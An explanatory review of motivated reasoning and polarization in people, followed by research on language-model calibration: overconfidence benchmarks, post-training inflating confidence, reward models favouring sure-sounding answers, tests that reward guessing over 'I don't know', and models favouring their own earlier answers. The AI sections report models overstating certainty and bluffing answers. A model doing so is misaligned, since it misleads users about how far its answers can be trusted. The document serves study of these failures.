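Haley's average confidence rises from 50% to 58%, and she could have predicted the rise. Her Brier score also improves, from 0.167 on the standard theory to 0.083, so she has good reason to do the search.

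In a preregistered experiment, Dorst tossed coins to decide which puzzles participants got. One group got a solvable puzzle if the coin landed heads, and another got one if it landed tails. On average, the first group ended up 57.7% confident that the coin had landed heads, and the second 36.3%. Other participants drew marbles from urns, which gave them evidence that could be strong or weak but was never ambiguous, and their confidence diverged much less.

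Dorst thinks that looking for flaws in a study is like looking for a word. If you find one, you have clear evidence, but if you don't, you may have missed it. People are better at finding flaws in arguments they disagree with, so they learn more by scrutinising those arguments. Each search can make their beliefs more accurate, even though many such searches polarize them. The philosopher Thomas Kelly also defends scrutinising surprising evidence more closely, but he thinks it can justify polarization only in people who don't realise they are being selective. Someone who knows that she looks for flaws only in evidence against her view should expect to find them there, and should become less confident in her view when she finds none.

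*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on the online forum LessWrong, supports the standard theory. One reason to support it is that in Dorst's model, Haley's confidence is 2/3 only when there is a word. If she could tell that her confidence was 2/3 rather than 1/3, she could infer that there was a word and become certain. Dorst answers that people can respond to a hint without knowing it, much as someone can understand an argument without being sure that she has. This seems plausible for word puzzles, but the result then depends on a hint that is always right and that Haley can only partly use.

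Dorst also concedes that his argument applies only to individual steps. Someone choosing a policy for her whole life would expect to be more accurate if she scrutinised both sides equally. So even if each step is rational, a person who can foresee the combined effect of the steps has a reason to change her habits.

The participants in the experiment had no reason to prefer heads to tails, but they still polarized. Whether or not they were rational, this shows that polarization does not prove motivated reasoning, even when an experimenter can predict its direction.

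### Does skill with numbers make partisans more biased?

If people reach the conclusions they want by building a case for them, those who are better at reasoning might be better at fooling themselves. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They gave 1,111 Americans a test of numeracy and then showed them the results of a made-up experiment. In one version, it was a trial of a skin cream:

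| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Patients who used the cream did worse. Only 75% of them got better (223 of 298), compared with 84% of those who didn't use it (107 of 128). At a glance, the cream seems to work because 223 is by far the largest number in the table. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether cities that banned carrying concealed handguns had more or less crime. The researchers also switched the column headings for some participants, which made the correct answer that the cream or the ban worked.

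More numerate people did better on the skin cream question. On the gun question, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's politics. Highly numerate partisans were about 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when that answer favoured their side than when it didn't. The gap was about 25 points for less numerate partisans.

Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill with numbers selectively, to protect the beliefs of their political group. But prior beliefs could produce the same result without that motive. Someone who believes that gun bans reduce crime has little reason to check the table if it seems to support her view at first glance. If it seems to show that bans increase crime, she may suspect a mistake and do the division. Checking helps only people who can do the division correctly, so the gap could be larger among numerate people.

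Later tests cast doubt on the result itself. *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) did not find that more numerate people were more biased. Neither did *No Association Between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023). These studies show that the extra bias among numerate people, which made the original study famous, is not a dependable finding, but they don't show that partisans are unbiased.

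*Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026) reports that people with higher cognitive ability were better at telling true news from false, even when the truth contradicted their own position. On some topics, however, people with higher ability showed more motivated reasoning, and motivated reasoning was generally stronger on more complex topics. Claims about particular topics need more testing than claims about the average, because some exceptions will appear by chance in a study of many topics.

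### Giving people a motive at random

Researchers can avoid the problem of prior beliefs by randomly assigning people a stake in the outcome. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of people the file of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One person played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Before negotiating, they predicted what a judge would award, and the researchers paid them for accurate predictions. The roles were random, so plaintiffs and defendants should have had the same prior beliefs on average.

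Plaintiffs predicted about $18,500 more than defendants did when people learned their roles before reading the file, and about $6,900 more when they learned them afterwards. Both groups of plaintiffs would have wanted a large award by the time they made their predictions, so much of the bias must have arisen while they were reading. This fits Kunda's account and Tetlock's finding that the wish to be accurate helps only if people have it before they see the evidence. People who know they are plaintiffs may also read the file for points to use in the negotiation, so wishful thinking may not explain the whole gap.

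Researchers can't assign people political wishes, but they can measure wishes and beliefs separately. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto, who asked people whether a policy worked and whether they supported it. Participants then judged the methods of a made-up study of the policy, with only some knowing its results. Those who didn't know the results couldn't favour the study for agreeing with their views, so their ratings served as an unbiased baseline. Both beliefs and wishes contributed to the bias. This is better evidence of motive than the original death penalty experiment, but people's answers about what works may already reflect what they support, and statistical controls can't fully separate the two.

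### Messages that carry no information

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2024) found a way to make prior beliefs irrelevant. He asked Americans questions with numerical answers, such as what the murder rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. They gave the median of their beliefs, the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received either a message that the true answer was higher than their number or a message that it was lower. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong, and they had to say how likely it was that the source was True News.

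Suppose a woman guesses 50 murders per million people, and the message says that the answer is higher. True News would send this message if the answer is above 50, and Fake News would send it if the answer is below 50. She thinks these are equally likely, so the message gives her no evidence about which source sent it, whatever she believed about crime beforehand. A general tendency to give new evidence too little weight would make no difference, because the message contains no evidence about its source.

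But a Republican might prefer to hear that murder rose under Obama, and a Democrat that it fell. Thaler treats a wish like this as an extra piece of evidence:

log-odds of True News after the message = log-odds before + *φ* × (*m*T − *m*F)

Here *m*T is how attractive it would be if the message were true, *m*F is how attractive it would be if the message were false, and *φ* is how strongly the person's wishes affect her reasoning. Someone who reasons honestly has a *φ* of zero.

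Among the 897 participants who preferred one party to the other, average trust was 9.1 percentage points higher for messages that suited their party than for messages that didn't. The difference was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics and larger for stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Participants also put more trust in messages suggesting that they had outperformed others. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with a new sample and a preregistered plan, and found the same main results.

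Participants also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on political topics, but not on neutral ones. If someone guesses too high, True News tells her that the answer is lower, and Fake News tells her that it is higher. Thaler suggests that she guessed too high partly because she wanted the answer to be high, and that the same wish makes her more likely to trust the false message.

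The design relies on people reporting their real medians. If their first guess was hasty and less favourable to their party than their considered opinion, a message in their party's favour would be informative after all. Thaler can't rule this out entirely, but participants spent about the same time on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds), so they didn't seem to think harder about one kind. Participants might also have answered only to express support for their party. But the half who made a second guess after the message were more likely to follow it when it favoured their party, as they would if they really trusted it more.

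### Good and bad news about oneself

Economists have used a different design to study what people believe about their own intelligence and looks. For example, a participant takes an intelligence test and says how likely she is to be in the top half. She then gets a signal about whether she is, which is right three times out of four. If she started at 50%, she should move to 75% after good news and 25% after bad news. If she instead moves to 70% after good news but only to 35% after bad news, she has given the good news more weight. Her prior belief can't explain the difference because the calculation already includes it.

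Studies conflict on whether people respond more to good news than to bad. Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, told students how they compared with others in intelligence and attractiveness, and found that the students responded more to good news. Thaler lists two other studies that found a similar asymmetry and five that did not. Some of the eight studies concerned money rather than the self, so they don't all test whether people favor good news about themselves.

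The confusion arises partly because people usually update too little after both good and bad news. In the example, the woman moves 20 points after good news and 15 after bad, when both should have moved her by 25. This general shortfall is larger than the difference between responses to good and bad news, which makes the difference hard to detect in a small study. Researchers also disagree about related experiments on whether people update more after good news about their future. Critics argue that the method can produce an asymmetry even in people who reason without bias, and defenders of the finding reject this.

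Wanting something to be true may affect what people remember later more than how they respond at first. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2020) gave people feedback on an intelligence test. Good and bad feedback both changed their beliefs at first, but a month later the effect of the bad feedback had largely faded. A study that measures beliefs only right after the feedback would miss this.

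### How large the effect of motive is

Thaler's experiment and the studies that randomly assign roles give the best evidence that wishes change beliefs, because prior beliefs can't easily explain their results. The feedback studies could in principle be as convincing, but their results are too mixed to settle the question. Experiments in which partisans rate evidence for and against their side can't show how much of the difference in ratings comes from motive.

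The effect Thaler found is moderate. Average trust across all the political messages was 57%, so a gap of 9 points means roughly 62% trust in welcome messages and 53% in unwelcome ones. Expressed as odds, trust in a welcome message was about 1.45 times as high as trust in an unwelcome one. In the earlier example of the believer and the sceptic, prior beliefs alone made the odds that the source was accurate about 4.5 times as high for one as for the other. When two partisans disagree strongly about whether to trust a study, motive may therefore account for only a small part of the disagreement.

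Motive also seems to explain only a little overprecision. Thaler's participants gave ranges they thought had a 50% chance of containing the right answer. On political topics, the ranges contained it 46.6% of the time (44.2% for strong partisans and 48.8% for moderates). On a question about a random number, in which nobody had a stake, the ranges contained the answer 54.6% of the time. Motivated reasoning would produce differences in this direction, but these are far smaller than the errors people make when asked for 90% ranges on ordinary subjects.

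Even the 9 points may not apply elsewhere. Thaler recruited his participants online, chose topics that divide Americans and gave people messages that carried no information, so nothing in the messages limited what they could conclude. If Kunda is right that people need a plausible case for what they want to believe, wishes should matter less when the evidence is clear. Hutmacher and colleagues report that motivated reasoning is most common when information is ambiguous. The effect could also build up over time. A person who trusts welcome news slightly too much a hundred times may end up with beliefs that look like ordinary priors in the next experiment.

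## How sure language models are, and how training inflates it

Language models also tend to be too sure of their answers, though wishful thinking is a less natural explanation for their overconfidence than for a partisan's. Post-training seems to make the problem worse.

### Eleven models on six tests

Michael and colleagues gave six sets of questions to 11 models from five developers and asked for the probability that each answer was right. The models all date from 2024 and 2025. On average they were 88% confident and got 79% right. (Averaging the published results for each model by question gives about 81% and 72%, which is the same nine-point gap.)

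The gap varied widely between tests, as these averages across the 11 models show:

| Test | Right answers | Average confidence | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| Rating ready-made answers, about half of them false | 52% | 69% | +17 |
| True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| Predicting someone's age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
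| Science trivia | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| Reading comprehension from a college entrance exam | 94% | 82% | −12 |

This is the hard-easy effect again, and Michael and colleagues attribute it to noise in the models' confidence, as others have done for people.

A test can be hard for one model and easy for another. On the logic puzzles, four models got at least 95% right, and none was more than five points overconfident. The other seven got 29–45% right but were 64–90% confident. These figures come from 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because the researchers dropped every question that any model had failed to answer in a readable format.

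In the second test in the table, the models rated answers that the researchers had supplied but the prompt presented as the models' own. On average, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was 96% confident in these answers, and OpenAI's o3 was 54% confident. Later experiments, described below, suggest that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be theirs, so this test may exaggerate how readily they accept false answers.

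For three of the models, the researchers could also read the token probabilities, which tended to be higher than stated confidence. But these models had written out their reasoning first. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the next answer token is almost bound to be C, so a high probability is little evidence that C is right.

### Predicting age at death

Michael and colleagues designed the life-expectancy test, LifeEval, so they could calculate how confident a model ought to be. A typical question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model has to guess his age at death and give the probability that the guess is within five years of the truth. Other questions use a margin of 1, 10 or 20 years.

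Suppose the model guesses 78. The right confidence is the probability that such a man dies between the ages of 73 and 83, which the researchers calculated from official American life tables. The tables give *q*ᵢ, the chance that a man who reaches age *i* dies at that age. Multiplying together his chances of surviving each year from 25 onwards gives *S*ᵢ, the chance that he reaches age *i* at all. For a guess *g* and a margin of *r* years,

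probability of success = sum of *S*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ over every age *i* from *g* − *r* to *g* + *r*.

This method largely avoids Dorst's objection to ordinary quizzes, because the researchers compare confidence directly with the strength of the evidence. It also lets them make the task harder without changing the subject matter.

The best possible guesses would have succeeded 56.8% of the time, and most of the models came within four points of that. They generally chose sensible ages, but their confidence didn't change enough with the margin. With a margin of one year, they were 34.2% confident on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they were 80.5% confident, but the true probability was 92.0%.

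Five of the models were reasoning models, which developers train to write a long reasoning trace before they answer. The researchers classed the other six as chat models.

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average true probability of success | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
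| Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The last row is 0 if confidence falls exactly as fast as the best possible chance of success, and 1 if confidence doesn't fall at all. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model, scored 1.00. Its confidence averaged about 80% and barely fell as the questions became harder.

Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memorizing the life tables, which are public and so were probably in the training text. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the answers for signs of specific figures from the tables. It found strong signs in half or more of the answers from three of the five reasoning models, but in almost none from the other two, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 itself. Yet the average confidence of those two was within about four points of the true probability.

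The reasoning and chat models also differed in size, age and training, so the comparison doesn't show that longer reasoning helps models match their confidence to difficulty. All the models wrote brief reasoning before they answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was in the chat group, adjusted its confidence to difficulty about as well as the average reasoning model.

### Newer models

Some newer models are much better at judging whether their answers are right. In *Confidence Bench*, published in July, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, the newest from early 2026. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no developer could train on them. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculations, the precise wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular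 kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that it was right.

The table shows the results for seven of the models and one human volunteer. The last column gives the base uncertainty, the Brier score each would have got by always giving their overall accuracy as their confidence.

| | Right answers | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Base uncertainty |
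|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 77% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

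Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so we can no longer assume that a leading model will be overconfident. Brier scores also improved steadily within some families, falling from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103 over three versions of Claude Opus and from 0.251 to 0.183 to 0.145 over three versions of Claude Sonnet. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the study, was by far the worst.

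ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out that five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses among four options and always says 25%. This baseline is harsher than it looks, because a guesser who is usually wrong and says so gets a good Brier score. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five, but its confidence was still informative, since it beat the base uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done at least as well by repeating their overall accuracy.

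The researchers also ran GPT-5 with three amounts of reasoning. Its Brier score was 0.141 with the least, 0.117 with the standard amount and 0.121 with the most. This is better evidence about reasoning than the comparison in the life-expectancy test, because the underlying model was the same each time. But the benefit was modest, and reasoning beyond the standard amount brought no further improvement. The human result is weaker evidence because it comes from one person, who had internet access and a minute per question.

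People rarely ask chatbots for a probability, so the wording of ordinary answers matters too. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked the answers to 22 of those questions. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current, or a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied to the whole country. Such answers contain no number that a researcher could check for calibration, but they sound surer than the evidence allows because they leave out a necessary caveat.

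### What post-training does to calibration

Pre-training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text. Suppose one word follows a certain phrase 70% of the time and another follows it the other 30%. The training penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A model that gives the two words 70% and 30% has an average penalty of 0.61. One that gives them 90% and 10% averages 0.76, so training pulls its 90% down towards 70%.

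In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a general version of this argument. If a model's higher probabilities are too high overall, scaling them down would reduce the model's training penalty, so training should not leave them that high. They also reprint OpenAI's calibration results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after pre-training but less so after reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training in which developers reward a model for good answers.

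In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the assistant versions of six open models with their base versions, which have had only pre-training. The models came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had 4 to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The researchers measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters A to D.

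The researchers ran the assistant versions in two ways. One used the same plain prompt as the base models, and the other used the normal chat format, in which special markers separate the user's messages from the assistant's. These are the averages for the six models:

| | Right answers | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base version | 68% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Assistant version, plain prompt | 72% | 0.193 | 0.218 |
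| Assistant version, chat format | 73% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Post-training made the models slightly more accurate but much worse calibrated. Calibration error rose in all six models, from 0.057 to 0.109 in the largest Llama model and from 0.062 to 0.421 in the smallest Gemma model. Most of the increase appeared even without the chat format.

Base models were well calibrated only in their token probabilities. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, the average calibration error was 0.39 for the base versions and 0.61 for the assistants in chat format. These errors are so large partly because the models had to rate all four options for each question. Three-quarters of those options were wrong, so habitually giving high percentages greatly increased the error.

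### Answers that appear to be the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's part of the conversation or the user's, and then measured the model's confidence in three ways. When the answer appeared as the assistant's own, average confidence was higher by

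- 16 points when they read the probability of the word "true"
- 18 points when they asked for a percentage
- 27 points when they asked for a phrase, from "very low" to "very high".

The difference ranged from 1.5 percentage points for the largest Llama model to 35 for the larger Qwen model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points on the three measures. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would have produced the opposite result.

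Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that an answer's appearance in the assistant's turn acts as evidence for it, since the model would presumably have written something else if another answer had seemed more likely. This would be sensible if the model had chosen the answer, but in the main experiment the researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's turn, so an option's appearance there was no sign that it was right.

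The bias also appeared on maths problems, on questions about common misconceptions and on MMLU questions without listed options, where the average differences were about 8 to 20 points. Some of the bias may come from the wording of the prompts, at least for percentages, because they asked about "your answer" when the answer was in the assistant's part and "the answer" when it was in the user's.

The finding suggests a remedy that requires no retraining. After a model answers, one can copy its answer into a new user message and ask how likely the answer is to be right. On MMLU, this lowered the average calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how the researchers measured confidence.

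The remedy leaves much of the overconfidence in place. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The totals averaged between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the assistant's answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. Also, when three-quarters of the rated answers are wrong, anything that lowers confidence in every answer will improve calibration. The researchers found no clear general separation between the models' confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. The remedy therefore helps reduce inflated confidence, but there is less evidence that it helps a user tell which answers to trust.

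### Rewards for sounding sure

Comparing a model before and after post-training can't show which part of the process inflates its confidence. One possible cause is the *reward model*. Developers collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and train this separate program to predict them. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident wording, the language model will learn to write confidently whether or not it is right.

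*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often favour highly confident answers, whether or not they are correct. The reward models may have learned this from people's preferences. Michael and colleagues suggest that if users prefer a model that sounds sure, training on their preferences will make it report more confidence.

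A preference for confident wording explains high stated confidence more easily than it explains the change in token probabilities. Rewards can produce that change even if nobody cares about tone. Suppose the evidence supports answer A with a probability of 60% and answer B with a probability of 40%, and a model draws its answers in those proportions. It will be right

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

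of the time. If it always answered A, it would be right 60% of the time. Training that rewards right answers therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although the evidence for A is no stronger than before. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), whom Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite, describe a related problem that they call preference collapse, in which training on human preferences leads a model to ignore alternative answers that may be correct.

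### Tests that reward guessing

Models show another kind of overconfidence when they give a definite answer instead of admitting that they don't know. Kalai and colleagues blame this on the way developers test models. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Such errors begin in pre-training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only from a text that states it. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a calibrated base model's error rate on such facts should be at least about as high as the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The proof uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good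 estimate of the probability that the next item will be new.

A model can make these mistakes without being overconfident. If it spreads its probability thinly over hundreds of dates, its low confidence in each one is correct. It goes wrong when it then states one of those dates as fact instead of writing "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary marking encourages language models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever there is any chance of being right.

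For example, two models might each be able to answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40. If one answers "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60, while the other, if it guesses, scores 70 on average and ranks higher despite giving about 30 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses a graded scale, but an "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

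Their solution is to subtract points for wrong answers. If the test designer wants a model to answer only when its confidence is above some threshold *t*, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive when *p* is greater than *t* and negative when *p* is less than *t*, so a model gains by answering only if its chance of being right is above the threshold. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75%, and 9 at 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) At the 75% threshold, the model that guesses in the example above would score 60 + 10 − 90 = −20 on average, while the other would still score 60.

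Some national exams have used penalties of this kind. Kalai and colleagues want designers to state the threshold in each question's instructions so that a model can adapt its answers. They also want the penalty in the mainstream tests that developers compete on, because one extra test of honesty would have little effect while many others reward guessing.

The arithmetic is sound, but it explains only why a model would answer, not why it would claim to be 95% sure. These tests don't mark stated confidence, so a model could guess at every question, say it was 25% confident in each guess, and lose no marks. We also can't tell from this argument how much bluffing comes from developers' pursuit of high scores. To find out, developers would have to train otherwise identical models under different marking rules.

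### Signals inside the models

Models may state the wrong confidence because they have no information about their own accuracy, or because they have it but don't use it. Experiments on small models favour the second explanation.

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) gave 1,000 trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B, an assistant model with 4 billion parameters. The model answered 57% correctly but reported near-maximum confidence on 98%. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.554). Cacioli then trained a *probe*, a simple program that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. The probe had an AUROC of 0.805.

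In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied how this hidden information relates to the confidence a model reports. A model processes text in a series of layers. Its activity at each layer is a list of thousands of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A probe finds a direction in this space along which some quantity, such as accuracy, tends to increase.

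The researchers had models answer each question 50 times to measure how often they were right. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the position of its activity along the accuracy direction correlated at 0.80 with this rate, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. The researchers also found a second direction, for stated confidence. The cosine of the angle between the two directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer, on a scale where 1 means they are the same, 0 means they are perpendicular and −1 means they are opposite.

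In a space with so many dimensions, two directions picked at random are nearly perpendicular, so the accuracy signal and stated confidence are about as unrelated in direction as they could be. A single pair of directions might miss some connection, so Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76–80 degrees, compared with 79 for random sets. Stated confidence may still contain information about accuracy, because activity can increase along two perpendicular directions at the same time.

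The confidence direction affects what a model reports. When Miao and Ungar added it to the activity of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's average stated confidence on maths problems rose from 45% to 86%. When they subtracted it, the average fell to 18%. They then adjusted stated confidence on each question to match the accuracy signal, which cut the calibration error on maths problems from 0.15–0.36 to 0.03–0.11 across three models. Directions found in base models also worked in the assistant versions, so post-training had not erased them.

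Miao and Ungar also conclude that reasoning about a problem interferes with confidence, but their experiment supports this claim less well. When the prompt asked only for confidence, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were somewhat similar, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it also asked for a solution, they were opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. However, that prompt asked for the confidence rating first, so the model hadn't yet written any reasoning that could interfere. In the life-expectancy test, the reasoning models gave their ratings after reasoning and were better calibrated than the chat models.

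Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that make it too sure of wrong answers. They used assistant versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, each with about 3 billion parameters. A model first answered a question, then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. If the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the right one, changed nothing else, and measured how the model's activity differed. They concentrated on cases where the model was much less confident with the right answer.

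The researchers traced the difference to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers. Eight of the ten most important components in the Qwen model were the same on all three sets of questions, so they seem to inflate confidence in general rather than on one subject. The researchers also found that these components respond to the model's answer largely regardless of whether it is right.

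Zhao and colleagues tested whether the components cause high confidence by replacing the activity of the top ten with a fixed average. On one set of trivia questions, this cut the Llama model's calibration error from 0.57 to 0.02, so the components clearly raise its stated confidence on those questions. But the new Brier score was 0.161, about what a model would get if it answered 20% of questions correctly and always said 20%. The change may have lowered the model's confidence without making it more informative. On MMLU, the same method reduced calibration error by only 3%, although a gentler method that subtracted part of the activity did better.

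These internal studies cover very few models, all of them small. Cacioli studied one model with 4 billion parameters, Miao and Ungar studied models from three families with 7 or 8 billion, and Zhao and colleagues studied two models with about 3 billion and repeated part of their work on one with 7 billion. Nobody has shown that larger models store accuracy and confidence the way these small ones do. The models that did best in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test are available only through their developers' services, so outside researchers can't examine their internal activity.

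## How language models defend answers they have already reached

Once a language model has given an answer, that answer becomes part of the text from which it predicts its next words, so it can affect the confidence and the reasons that follow. People also tend to stand by their choices. Researchers can delete a model's answer from the conversation and ask again, whereas they can't make a person forget a choice just made.

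### Hiding a model's first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. They asked it 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak is at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. They rescaled the model's token probabilities to fit its accuracy on similar questions, then used them to calculate its confidence.

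In a second message, the researchers told Gemma that another language model, the adviser, had considered the same question. They also stated the adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% (chance) to 100%. The adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They either left Gemma's first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". Gemma then gave its final answer.

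Gemma switched answers in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden, but in only 13.1% when it was shown. Most switches came after the adviser disagreed. In those cases, Gemma switched 85.0% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was shown. When the adviser gave no answer, Gemma sometimes switched if its first answer was hidden, but never if it was shown.

Seeing the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by an average of 21 percentage points. This increase was unwarranted because the first answer was a random draw from probabilities that Gemma could recompute from the question, so it gave the model almost no new information.

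Kumaran and colleagues tested three possible explanations. One was that Gemma copied its first answer without processing the question again. To test this, they had it pick the even number from a pair and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed these wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own answers only 8.8% of the time, which rules out simple copying.

Another possible explanation was that models give more weight to anything written in the conversation than to what they learned in training. The researchers tested this by inventing cities and listing their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the first answer and the facts were in the conversation. Gemma still switched answers only 17.2% of the time when it could see its first one, compared with 33.2% when it couldn't.

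Finally, they told Gemma that the first answer had come from a different model. The effect disappeared, and Gemma switched answers 33.2% of the time when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it wasn't. The bias therefore depends on whether the answer is presented as Gemma's own, much as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found for stated confidence.

GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, also switched less when they could see their first answers. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* tested 19 models on tasks adapted from studies of people, and reports that models may also favour their earlier choices when evaluating options.

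### Overreacting to disagreement

Kumaran and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate how confident Gemma should have been after receiving the advice. Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in its answer (odds of 4 to 1), and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The adviser is 7/3 times as likely to disagree if the answer is wrong as if it is right, so the odds should fall to 12 to 7, or 63%. If the adviser agrees, confidence should rise to 90%.

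The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the correct level, in percentage points:

| | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser gives no answer | 0 | +21 |
| Adviser agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Adviser disagrees | −30 | +9 |

When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, disagreement lowered its confidence by 2.58 times as much as it should have, while agreement raised it by only about 1.1 times the correct amount. The 100% limit on confidence probably exaggerates this contrast. If confidence starts at 80% and a 90% accurate adviser agrees, it should rise by 17 points, so even a jump to 100% would be only 1.16 times the correct increase.

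The confidence levels below which Gemma switched answers are clearer evidence that it overreacted. By Bayes' rule, a reasoner should switch only if their confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. With its first answer hidden, Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below 92% when the adviser's accuracy was 60%, and below 96% when it was 70%. Even when the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, described in the message as no better than chance, Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below 77%.

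When Gemma could see its answer and the adviser disagreed, the two biases partly cancelled, so its confidence was only 9 points too high. Someone who tested only this case might conclude that it weighed advice fairly well.

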